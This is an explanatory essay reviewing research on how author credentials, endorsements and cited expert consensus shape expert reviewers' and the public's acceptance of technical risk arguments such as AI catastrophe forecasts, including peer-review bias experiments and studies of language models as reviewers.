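# How credentials and endorsements affect expert acceptance of technical risk arguments

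## What readers go on when they cannot check a technical risk argument

A technical risk argument is an argument that a technology could cause serious harm, based on models, theory or data that most readers cannot check. Programmers made such arguments in the 1990s about software that stored years as two digits, and many researchers now make them about artificial intelligence. Readers who cannot follow the reasoning still have to judge the argument, so they turn to source cues, which are facts about who makes or backs a claim. Social psychologists have studied this habit for decades, mostly with students as subjects, and philosophers have asked when it is reasonable.

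In a hypothetical case, a civil servant has one afternoon to read a 150-page report forecasting that AI systems will cause a disaster within twenty years. The author has a doctorate in computer science and runs a small research institute. The report includes equations, a simulation and a long appendix, and a Nobel laureate recommends it on the cover.

A reader who cannot check a whole technical argument can still check some of the reasons given for it, for example by redoing a sum or looking up whether a cited accident happened. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls such statements exoteric. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot establish whether they are true, nor can she judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman allows that a novice who watches two experts debate may notice that one answers every objection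 and the other does not, and may infer that the first knows more, but he warns that a well-coached speaker can fake this. A report read alone gives her even less evidence, because its author chose which objections to print.

A reader who cannot check a technical risk argument has to rely on cues. The author's doctorate is a credential, a mark of personal standing. Goldman treats credentials as condensed expert opinion, because examiners attest that the holder has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic to the field. But a forecast of an unprecedented disaster goes well beyond anything they examined. A Nobel laureate's recommendation is an endorsement, public backing by someone who did not write the document, and the prize may have been for work in another subject. Technical form is also a cue, though it looks like part of the reasoning. Equations that a reader cannot follow mainly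 show her that the author has some technical skill. A closely dated narrative, such as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, presents a similar difficulty.

The remaining cue is whether the speaker has a stake in the conclusion. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have tended to fund studies of drugs they already had reason to trust, but a reader still has good reason to consider it. Knowing about experts' interests helps a reader choose between them only when those interests differ. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when every expert may have a stake, or when she cannot tell which ones do, and suspects that this is the usual situation.

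Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: arguments, agreement among experts, credentials, interests and track record. In *Expertise and public policy*, the Australian Parliamentary Library turns nearly the same list into questions for policy makers to ask, reasoning that people who cannot judge what to believe can still judge whom to believe. The civil servant's report contains nothing about its author's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of the five.

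### Four meanings of acceptance

The laureate's name could affect readers in four ways: they may pay attention, agree, change a probability estimate, or act. "Acceptance" in what follows always means one of these, and one can easily occur without the others. The name may only get the report read. The civil servant may agree that the danger deserves study without changing her estimate of the chance of disaster. If her estimate rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, it has increased tenfold, though she still thinks the author is wrong. Her minister may order an inquiry without believing the report, because ignoring a Nobel laureate would be hard to defend later.

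*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters, people selected for a record of accurate short-term forecasts whatever their field. The specialists were more pessimistic, most of all about the long-run threat from AI. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither had materially changed the other's estimates. They had exchanged millions of words, according to an earlier account of the tournament, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023). The organisers did not vary who appeared to be speaking, so the result does not isolate the effect of any cue. It does show that engagement with a risk argument is not a reliable sign that estimates are about to shift.

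### Two routes to persuasion

The standard psychological account of when cues matter is the elaboration likelihood model. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, developed it to explain why studies had found that expert sources sometimes increased persuasion, sometimes made no difference and sometimes reduced it. By elaboration they mean careful thought about the arguments that bear on an issue. People who are both motivated and able to think carefully take the central route, and the quality of the arguments largely determines whether they are persuaded. When motivation or ability is low, people take the peripheral route and rely on simpler cues, such as the speaker's expertise. The two routes are the ends of a continuum.

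The ability to assess a message matters most for technical subjects. Petty and Cacioppo hold that a highly motivated person who lacks this ability may have to rely on cues. The civil servant could care a great deal about AI and still be in this position.

In the best-known test, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), the psychologists Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam. They varied motivation by telling some students that the exam might start the following year and others that it might start in ten years, long after they had left. They attributed the proposal either to a class at a local high school or to a national commission led by a Princeton professor. Each recording gave eight arguments, all strong or all weak.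 The table gives average attitudes to the exam on a standardised scale, where higher means more favourable. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam was due the next year and would affect the students themselves, the quality of the arguments made a large difference to how persuaded they were, and the source made little. When it was ten years away, a weak case from the commission persuaded students almost as much as a strong one. The effect of argument quality was statistically significant only in the next-year condition, and the effect of source only in the ten-year condition.

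The result is slightly less solid than its fame suggests. The interaction between source and personal relevance barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two sources also differed less than the two sets of arguments did. On an 11-point scale, students rated the commission 6.8 and the high-school class 5.7 for being qualified to speak, while they rated the weak arguments 4.5 and the strong ones 8.9. The speaker's rating for qualification rose from 4.9 with weak arguments to 7.6 with strong ones, a larger difference than the one between the commission and the class. Readers evidently use arguments to judge a source as well as using the source to judge arguments. Every student could understand the case for an exam, so the experiment did not test the effect of low ability. It also measured only agreement, not probability estimates or action.

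Other experiments fit the pattern. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found that using sports celebrities instead of ordinary citizens to endorse a product made more difference when the audience had little involvement in it. Chaiken (1980) found that uninvolved students responded more to one argument from a likable speaker than to five from an unlikable one, while involved students leaned slightly the other way. Petty and colleagues objected to this kind of design because a listener can count arguments without weighing any of them. A reader can likewise see that a report has 150 pages and a long appendix without weighing its arguments.

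Petty and Cacioppo hold that attitudes formed by weighing arguments (the central route) last longer, resist counterargument better and predict behaviour better than attitudes formed from cues. If so, agreement won by a famous name is a poor guide to later action. They also accept that a cue can change how closely someone reads. Seeing the laureate's name might lead the civil servant to read the appendix closely, which would make agreement more likely if the report is sound but less likely if it is bad.

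Some researchers dispute the division into two routes. In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff preferred a model based on the limits of mental capacity, and Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a single route. The dispute is about mechanism, but for risk arguments the useful part of the elaboration likelihood model is its claim that cues gain weight as people scrutinize an argument less. The experiments above support this claim, at least when people scrutinize less because they lack interest.

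Petty and Cacioppo count knowledge of the topic as part of a reader's ability to evaluate an argument, so a domain expert, someone with recognised training or research experience in the subject, should weigh the reasons and care less about the name on the cover. Experiments on expert reviewers have tested this. But a report on AI catastrophe draws on machine learning, economics, computer security and forecasting, and hardly anyone is a domain expert in all of them. A machine-learning researcher reading its economic model may depend on cues as much as the civil servant does, possibly without noticing.

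People who know a topic well also bring existing beliefs to it. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective scrutiny from biased scrutiny, in which such beliefs steer the reader towards favourable or unfavourable thoughts. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, proposed that a personal stake in the outcome produces unbiased reading only in people who know little about the topic, and its experiments gave this some support. An expert may therefore resist the influence of a famous name and still read the argument unfairly. Experts are also busy, and those without time to examine a report may rely on credentials, much as uninterested readers do.

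### How far a cue should move an estimate

Relying on cues can be perfectly rational. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment, most simply in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the civil servant gives the report's forecast a 10% chance of being right, her odds are 1 to 9. She might think the laureate would endorse 30% of correct reports of this kind and 10% of incorrect ones, which gives an endorsement a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying her odds by 3 makes them 3 to 9, so the endorsement raises her estimate to 25%.

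A cue such as an endorsement can be good evidence and still mislead most of the people who follow it, if the claim was improbable to begin with. Suppose that ten of a hundred forecasting reports are correct, and that a laureate endorses three of those ten and nine of the ninety incorrect ones. Nine of the twelve endorsed reports would be wrong. A reader who relies on the laureate's endorsement has therefore reasoned well, but the forecast she accepts is still probably wrong.

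More often, the reader has the ratio wrong. Perhaps the publisher approached twenty laureates with the same habits, each deciding independently, and would have printed any name that came back. She couldn't learn this from the cover. The chance of getting at least one endorsement is then about 88% for an incorrect report and almost 100% for a correct one. The ratio falls to about 1.1, so learning that a laureate endorses the report should raise her confidence that it is correct from 10% to 11%.

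Goldman works through in detail how much a second endorsement adds. If Y backs a claim that X already backs, the extra factor is the probability that Y agrees given that X does and the claim is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees given that X does and the claim is false. That factor is 1, so Y's endorsement adds nothing, if Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says (both probabilities are 1) or a colleague who goes along with X 80% of the time regardless of the truth (both are 0.8). In the civil servant's case, a second laureate who judged the report independently, with the same likelihood ratio of 3, would take her from 25% to 50%, while one who went by the first laureate's name would leave her at 25%. Y's endorsement can add evidence even if Y did not work in isolation, as long as Y examined X's reasons and would have been more likely to refuse had the claim been false.

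Credentials from the wrong field can mislead readers in a similar way. A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, complained that the economist Edward Yardeni, one of the most quoted forecasters of disaster from the Y2K bug, had no apparent background in developing or maintaining software. His standing as an economist was weak evidence about how many programs would fail, though it might have been good evidence about how failures would spread through an economy.

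### Why risk claims give so little feedback

A reader can correct a badly judged likelihood ratio by checking whether a source's claims turn out to be true. Goldman's example is a forecast of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people cannot check the forecast today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it that day. An astronomer who is right about several eclipses earns trust from people who know no astronomy.

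Expertise depends on the same kind of feedback. Kahneman and Klein started with opposing views of expert judgment, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, call for feedback that is immediate and accurate. Fire commanders get such feedback, and their colleagues also see the results, so a reputation among firefighters is some evidence of skill. The finding applies only partly to written arguments about AI, because a writer can lay out each step rather than rely on a snap intuition. It still gives a reason to doubt that eminence in AI research brings skill at forecasting AI disasters, since nobody has been able to practice making such forecasts and learn from the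 results.

Because disasters are rare, a forecaster's track record gives even a patient reader little to go on. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance by 2050 and another gives it 1%. If 2050 passes without a disaster, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 to 0.99, or about 0.91, which barely favours the second forecaster. Only the disaster itself would strongly favour one of them, and by then knowing which one was more accurate would have lost most of its use. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows drew a related lesson from the story of the boy who cried wolf, that a warning can be wrong one time and right the next.

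Acting on a warning can also remove the evidence that would show whether it was right. Governments and companies spent heavily on fixing the date fault before 2000, and little went wrong. Either the repairs averted a disaster or the warnings were exaggerated, and the quiet New Year is consistent with both. *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)*, on the blog Unintended Consequences, suggests a comparison with countries that did not make the same effort. If an AI warning persuaded every leading developer to hold back, there would be no comparable group that had ignored it.

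## How an author's name changes expert reviewers' judgments

Experimenters can use peer review to test whether domain experts really do care less about an author's name. Journals and conferences ask researchers in the field to judge a manuscript before publishing it, and an experimenter can send the same manuscript to different reviewers under different names. If the verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference. Researchers call it status bias when people judge the same work differently because of its author's standing.

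In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists receive too much credit for their contributions, while little-known scientists receive too little for comparable ones. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. The advantage can accumulate because a known name attracts readers, some of whom cite the work, which makes the name better known.

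Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured the effect in an experiment using a manuscript on speculation in asset markets that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so their affiliation gave reviewers no reason to prefer one to the other. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and each saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Nobody had posted the paper online, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

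The experimenters also varied when the name appeared. Some researchers saw it in both the invitation email and the manuscript. Others saw it only on the manuscript, after they had agreed to read the paper. The journal received 534 reports.

| Name in invitation | Name on manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
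| None | None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% | 51% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% | 18% |

### Agreeing to read

An author's name can affect whether experts agree to review a paper. Among the researchers who answered the invitation, 38.5% agreed when the email named Smith, the famous author, 30.7% when it named nobody, and 28.5% when it named Inoua, the obscure one. Smith's rate was significantly higher statistically than the other two, but the difference between Inoua and no name was small enough to be chance.

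Computer scientists show a similar preference when they choose what to review. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two groups, only one of which saw authors' names and affiliations. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names bid for 22% fewer, about 20 each instead of 25. Their bids also favoured papers from leading universities and companies. This preference was modest, and for famous individual authors it was too small to distinguish from zero.

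Visible names also affect who agrees to review. In the finance experiment, 52% of reviewers who agreed to review the paper knowing it was Inoua's recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who first saw his name on the manuscript. People willing to review an unknown author apparently judged the paper less harshly. The 52% rejection rate was not significantly higher than the 48% for the paper with no name at all. The 65% figure would therefore overstate what an unknown author loses in ordinary reviewing, where the invitation names the author. Smith benefited greatly whether or not the invitation named him.

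### Judging the content

To isolate the effect of the name on judgment, Huber and colleagues focused on the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation had named nobody. These reviewers had all agreed to read the same anonymous abstract, yet the rejection rate still ranged from 23% for the laureate to 65% for the junior author. The difference matters because this journal published 93% of the manuscripts that survived the first round of review.

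The reviewers also rated six features of the paper. All six ratings were higher under Smith's name than under no name. Inoua's name lowered three of them compared with no name: whether the information was new, whether the data supported the conclusions, and whether the figures and tables were appropriate.

Reviewers may favor famous authors because they read them more charitably. If a paper does not defend an assumption in its model, a reviewer may suppose that a laureate had a good reason and left it out, but that an unknown author overlooked the problem. Huber and colleagues compare their result to the halo effect, in which a good first impression raises people's ratings of things they have not examined. They acknowledge that they cannot identify the mechanism from their data. They also did not plant known errors in the manuscript, so their study cannot show whether a famous name makes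 reviewers miss errors.

In an older experiment, recounted by Tomkins and colleagues, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve articles that prestigious journals had already published and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and institutions, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Editors or reviewers recognised three of the articles. Of the nine that went through full review, the journals rejected eight, often for serious flaws in method. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names, so nobody knows whether those names had hidden the flaws or how many articles would have failed a second time anyway. Inconsistent reviewing could explain some of the rejections. When a leading machine-learning conference sent some papers through two parallel committees, the results implied that a second committee would accept only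 38% to 64% of the papers that the first had accepted.

Finance reviewers with many citations were about as likely to reject the paper as those with few, and the authors' names had no detectably different effect on the two groups. Everyone in the sample had recently published in a finance journal, so the study compared experts with more eminent experts. It cannot show whether reviewers who knew this kind of model well were less influenced by the names.

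Experts who comment on public questions often judge short claims rather than whole manuscripts. In *Who Said or What Said?*, Javdani and Chang (2018) asked 2,425 economists in nineteen countries how far they agreed with fifteen statements by prominent economists, on subjects such as inequality, free markets and intellectual property. For each statement, a respondent saw a mainstream source, a less mainstream one or no source, chosen at random. Replacing the mainstream source with a less mainstream one reduced agreement by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move an average respondent from the 50th percentile of agreement to the 40th. Removing the mainstream source reduced agreement by more than a third of a standard deviation.

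When asked how people should evaluate arguments, 82% of the same economists said that only the content should matter. About 18% said that both content and author should matter, and 0.5% said that only the author should. On average, however, the author's name did affect the economists' own judgments.

Javdani and Chang interpret the result as ideological bias. As evidence, they report that switching to a less mainstream source reduced agreement almost six times as much among economists on the far right as among those on the far left. But ideology may not explain the whole result. Statements with no source won less agreement on average than statements with a less mainstream one, which suggests that attributing a claim to any recognised economist helped it. The name can also change what a short statement means. A critic of capitalism who says that markets need firm rules means something different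 from a defender of free trade who says the same, so an economist might reasonably agree with one and hesitate over the other. This is less of a problem with a full manuscript, because the authors explain what they mean.

### Recommending and deciding

In the conference experiment by Tomkins and colleagues, each of 500 papers went to four reviewers, two who could see who wrote it and two who could not. The experimenters used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of quality, then estimated how much an author's standing affected the other reviewers' recommendations. A famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. For a paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a favourable recommendation, a famous author would raise the chance to about 41% and a top company to about 47%.

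Reviewers who saw authors' names gave nearly the same average scores as those who didn't, so the names shifted favour from some authors to others.

Two features of the design make these figures less reliable. The conference assigned papers partly based on reviewers' bids, so a reviewer who saw names may have bid for a paper because she already liked the author's work. The measure of quality was also noisy, since two reviewers who scored the same paper without seeing names agreed only loosely (a correlation of 0.38). If famous authors' papers were better in ways those scores missed, some of the apparent effect of names would be due to quality.

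More recent evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers but lets authors post a public draft before review, so reviewers can often find out who wrote a paper. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared papers with and without such drafts among more than 18,000 submissions to the 2026 conference. Papers from higher-ranked institutions received higher ratings in both groups, but the gap was larger among papers with public drafts. When the analysis averaged over all of a paper's authors, the gap between the highest and lowest ranks of institution was about 0.19 points larger for those papers, on a ten-point scale. When it used only the first author, the difference between the two groups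 was indistinguishable from chance.

An author's standing had the most influence on papers near the borderline between acceptance and rejection. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, examined 10,416 such papers from 2019 to 2025. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than those with one. The gap was 3.4 points where a public draft revealed the authors and 0.2 points where none did. It arose in the final decisions of area chairs, the senior reviewers who settle close cases. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable gap in the reviewers' scores, whereas Zhao and colleagues found a small effect there.

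Researchers could not randomly assign which authors posted a draft in either ICLR study, so those who did may differ in other ways from those who did not. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of five years of ICLR data, which found that posting a draft had a small effect on acceptance, similar for authors of high and low reputation. They take this as support for their method, but it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. If seeing names led reviewers to favour eminent authors, posting a draft should have helped those authors more.

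The effects at ICLR are far smaller than the gap of more than 40 points between Smith and Inoua. This is surely in part because very few pairs of authors are as far apart as a Nobel laureate and a researcher with 42 citations. The finance reviewers also saw the name on the title page, while ICLR reviewers had to look for it. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* found that, across 71 computer-science conferences, newcomers had a smaller share of the papers where reviewers could see names, though the study only compared conferences and did not assign the rules at random. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found only weak evidence of such bias in reviews of short abstracts. Controlled experiments are hard to arrange, as *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* points out, and most cover a single journal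 or conference. There is good evidence that names can change expert verdicts, but it does not support one typical figure for how much.

### Language models as reviewers

Some reviewers now use language models to help write their reports, and the civil servant might well ask a model to assess her report. A model can judge the same manuscript many times with no record of its earlier judgments, so researchers can change only the author between attempts.

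In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine language models review 252 ICLR papers and varied the author's university. Most final ratings did not change. When GPT-4o mini reviewed papers the conference had accepted, 78.5% of comparisons were ties, the version from a highly ranked university got the higher rating in 15.3%, and the version from a lower-ranked one did in 6.2%. All nine models tended to favor the highly ranked universities. Crediting the author with 100 papers at leading venues, instead of none, had a stronger effect, and some models rated the more published author higher in over 40% of comparisons. One model wrote in its review that the authors' affiliation with Carnegie Mellon University was a good sign.

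In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found smaller differences when they tested GPT-4o mini on ten papers from a leading journal. Replacing Harvard or Stanford with a little-known state university lowered the model's quality scores by about 1% when it acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. It recommended rejection 7.2% of the time, up from 6.7%. All ten papers were good enough for that journal to publish, which left little room for a name to change the decision.

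Newer models show the same tendency. Zhao and colleagues had five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rate 600 ICLR submissions. They described the author either as a less established researcher with few publications or as a well-known senior figure with over 100,000 citations. The senior description raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.6 points in four of the five models. That is more than the extra effect the same team estimated for human reviewers, but the comparison is loose because the models read an explicit description of the author's standing and most human reviewers did not. A model's assessment of a report may therefore depend on the author's reputation unless the reader removes the name first.

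### Whether the name is fair evidence

A reviewer accused of status bias can reasonably reply that authors with strong records may tend to write better papers. No reviewer can check everything, so the author's name is some evidence about the parts she has not checked.

Suppose 60% of a laureate's manuscripts are sound, compared with 20% of a newcomer's, so the odds that a manuscript is sound are 3 to 2 for the laureate and 1 to 4 for the newcomer. A reviewer reads one manuscript from each and finds the same moderately good signs in both, with a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds become 9 to 2 for the laureate, or 82%, and 3 to 4 for the newcomer, or 43%. If she recommends any manuscript that is more likely sound than not, she will accept the first and reject the second. If she had checked every step and reached a likelihood ratio of 100 for both, she would be at least 96% confident in either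 manuscript. On this account, it can be rational to give weight to a name, but the weight should shrink as the reader checks more.

Howell and colleagues reject this defence for their own experiment. They argue that because the text was identical in every condition, the university's prestige added no information about the work, and any effect it had was bias. But only the experimenters knew that the text was identical. A reviewer who sees one version does not know whether the data are reliable or whether the author left out a failed test, and the author's record may bear on both. An experiment that holds the text fixed can show that a name changed a reviewer's verdict. To show that this was a mistake, one would also need to know how often work by such authors turns out to be sound, and whether she gave the name more weight than that record justifies.

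Some evidence suggests that authors' standing predicts quality, at least as reviewers measure it. At ICLR, ratings rose with institutional rank even among papers whose authors reviewers could not easily look up, and the rise was about 70% as steep as among papers whose authors were easy to find. Reviewers may still have guessed some authors, and they may share tastes with people at prestigious institutions. But a large part of the advantage evidently did not depend on a visible name.

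Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether area chairs held some authors to a higher standard because of their institution's prestige, their country or their gender. If chairs did, only the stronger papers by those authors would be accepted, and these should do better afterwards than other accepted papers with the same scores. Their rejected papers should do better too, because the chairs would have turned away some good ones. The team compared later citations, originality and, for rejected papers, where they eventually appeared. In 27 tests, they found no reliable sign of a higher standard. As they acknowledge, this does not rule out improper use of names. An area chair who treated prestige as an accurate guide to quality would produce the same result, and blind review forbids this even if the guide is accurate. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because prestige itself attracts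 them.

The defence is weaker for the finance experiment. Smith's name improved reviewers' ratings of the paper's organisation and of its figures and tables. Reviewers could see these for themselves, so his reputation should have added little, and the general rise in ratings looks more like a halo effect than careful inference. Javdani and Chang found that economists were as confident in their judgments when a statement had no source as when it had one. This is a smaller reason for doubt. If the economists had knowingly used the source as evidence, at least some of them would probably have been less confident without it.

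An editor can also count an author's name more than once, just as a reader can overcount endorsements that were influenced by earlier ones. If she knows that a laureate wrote a paper, and three reviewers who relied on his name all send favourable reports, she may count much of the same evidence four times.

### From manuscripts to risk arguments

The reviewers in these experiments judged a finance model, research papers and general statements about economics, not technical risk arguments. They reported whether they would read the work, agree with it or recommend publishing it. None of the experiments measured how much a name changes an expert's estimate of the probability of a disaster. In the closest work on AI, machine-learning researchers rated readings about AI safety, but the readings were different texts by different authors, so the study could not separate the effect of the name from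 the effect of the argument.

The effect might be larger for risk arguments, because a report on AI catastrophe spans several fields and an expert reading it has more reason to rely on the author's reputation than someone reviewing a paper in her own specialty. But it might also be smaller, because many experts already hold firm views about AI risk, while few of the finance reviewers can have held firm views about an unpublished model of asset trading. The economists' responses to less mainstream sources varied greatly with their politics, and a famous name on a warning about AI might likewise help persuade readers who already half agree with it and have little effect on the rest.

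## How expert titles and reported expert opinion affect the public

The public often encounters technical risk arguments as a sentence or two in the news, attributed to a named expert. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, reports the best-known early test of how a source's name affects readers. Hovland and Weiss gave American college students short articles on four disputed questions and credited each article to either a source the students trusted or one they distrusted. One question, whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic-powered submarine, was technical and hard for students to check. They credited the same text on this question to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, for others.

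Averaged over the four topics, a net share of about 23% of students moved towards the article's position when it came from a trusted source, compared with 7% when it came from a distrusted one. The gap varied widely by topic. On the submarine, the net share was 36% when the source was Oppenheimer and zero when it was *Pravda*, but on whether television would close cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

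Four weeks later the advantage had gone. Students who had read a trusted source had drifted back towards their old opinions, while those who had read a distrusted one had moved closer to the article's position. Both groups remembered the content about equally well, so Hovland and Weiss suggested that students had stopped connecting it with its source. Psychologists call the delayed rise in agreement with distrusted sources the sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) could produce it reliably only when people learned who the source was after reading the message. Readers of a report with a laureate's name on its cover see the name first, so the sleeper effect may not apply there. It is more relevant that a trusted name's advantage fades, because a risk argument about the coming decades needs agreement that lasts longer than a month.

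Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) tested whether people across cultures find a statement more credible when it is credited to a scientist. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries passages of impressive-sounding nonsense, each credited to a scientist or a spiritual guru. In every country, people found the scientist's nonsense more credible on average. About 76% of participants rated it at or above the midpoint of the credibility scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. Religious participants showed a smaller preference for the scientist. The passages contained no argument, so participants had little to judge except the speaker. The experiment shows how much benefit of the doubt people give a scientist when they can't make sense of a text, but not that anyone came to believe the nonsense. Laypeople reading a page of equations are in roughly the same position as these participants.

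### Credibility and changed belief

Recent experiments on titles have produced conflicting results. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, showed 180 people medical posts laid out like those on the social network X. Participants rated posts as more credible when the sender's display name included "Dr." or "MD", and the two titles worked equally well. The title accounted for about a tenth of the variation in ratings. On average, a post from a "Dr." moved participants 18% of the way from their initial trust in a medical statement to complete trust, compared with 0.3% for a post from a sender without a title. Adding a link to a scientific source made no detectable difference, though the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

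A much larger experiment on AI found that the source of a message had almost no effect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's effect on the environment, either hopeful or worrying, and credited it to scientific research or to a news article. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The worrying text lowered ratings by 28 points when credited to research and by 30 when credited to the news. The hopeful text raised them by 20 and 21 points. The source made a statistically significant difference to only one of the many outcomes the team measured, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge.

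However, the contrast between sources was weak, because both versions gave the same precise figures and a reader of the news version could reasonably have assumed that scientists had produced them. The worrying text also changed beliefs more than policy views. It lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 29 points overall but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points, on a scale of the same length.

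*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues varied the stated author of short policy arguments. One of the four messages was a technical risk argument that geoengineering is too dangerous to consider. The 1,601 American participants read text labeled as written by a human policy expert, text labeled as written by an expert AI model, or text with no label. Support shifted by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the label had no significant effect on this shift, although 92% of participants said they believed the label.

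The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Hoogeveen's and Li's participants mainly rated how credible a message was, while Brodeur's and Gallegos's reported their own views of AI or of a policy. Someone can find a doctor's post credible without changing their own opinion. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, because Hovland and Weiss did find changed opinions, and the label in Gallegos's study made no difference to how accurate participants rated the text either.

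The amount of reasoning readers are given probably matters as well. Gallegos and colleagues gave readers a paragraph of arguments on a subject that was not especially polarising, and Brodeur and colleagues gave them statistics. These readers could respond to the content, as Petty and Cacioppo's students did when the exam affected them, but readers of nonsense could not. The sources also differed less in credibility in the newer experiments. A scientist and a journalist reporting on science are close, whereas Oppenheimer and *Pravda* were far apart for an American student in the early Cold War. For warnings about AI, these results suggest that an expert's title will matter more when the public gets a bare assertion than when it gets reasons it can follow.

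### What happens when people hear that experts agree

A consensus message tells people what share of experts hold a view, or what experts typically estimate. Most research on these messages concerns climate change, where the usual message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2015) proposed that belief in the consensus is a "gateway" because people who learn of it become more convinced that warming is real and worrying, and then more willing to support action. The legal scholar Dan Kahan (2017) reanalysed their data and objected that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their own beliefs about climate or their support for action.

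Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. Their own beliefs about climate change shifted far less, by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average participant to between the 52nd and 54th percentiles. Worry rose by about 0.05 standard deviations, an estimate compatible with no effect, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. A second version, which added that 88% of climate scientists regard climate change as a crisis, was no more effective.

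A consensus message evidently changes what people think experts believe much more than it changes what they believe themselves. The larger effect is also the easiest to produce, since a person who has just read "97%" can repeat it when asked what share of scientists agree. The smaller effects are still useful to a campaigner, because a sentence costs almost nothing to print and the message worked better on people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned right.

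Visible disagreement among experts weakens their influence on the public. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found in a survey experiment that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. Derek Koehler (2016) told people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with a claim, and also showed some participants one comment from each side. Those who read the comments saw less difference between questions on which nearly all the economists agreed and questions that divided them. The comments made the panel look more evenly split than it was, even though participants had the exact numbers.

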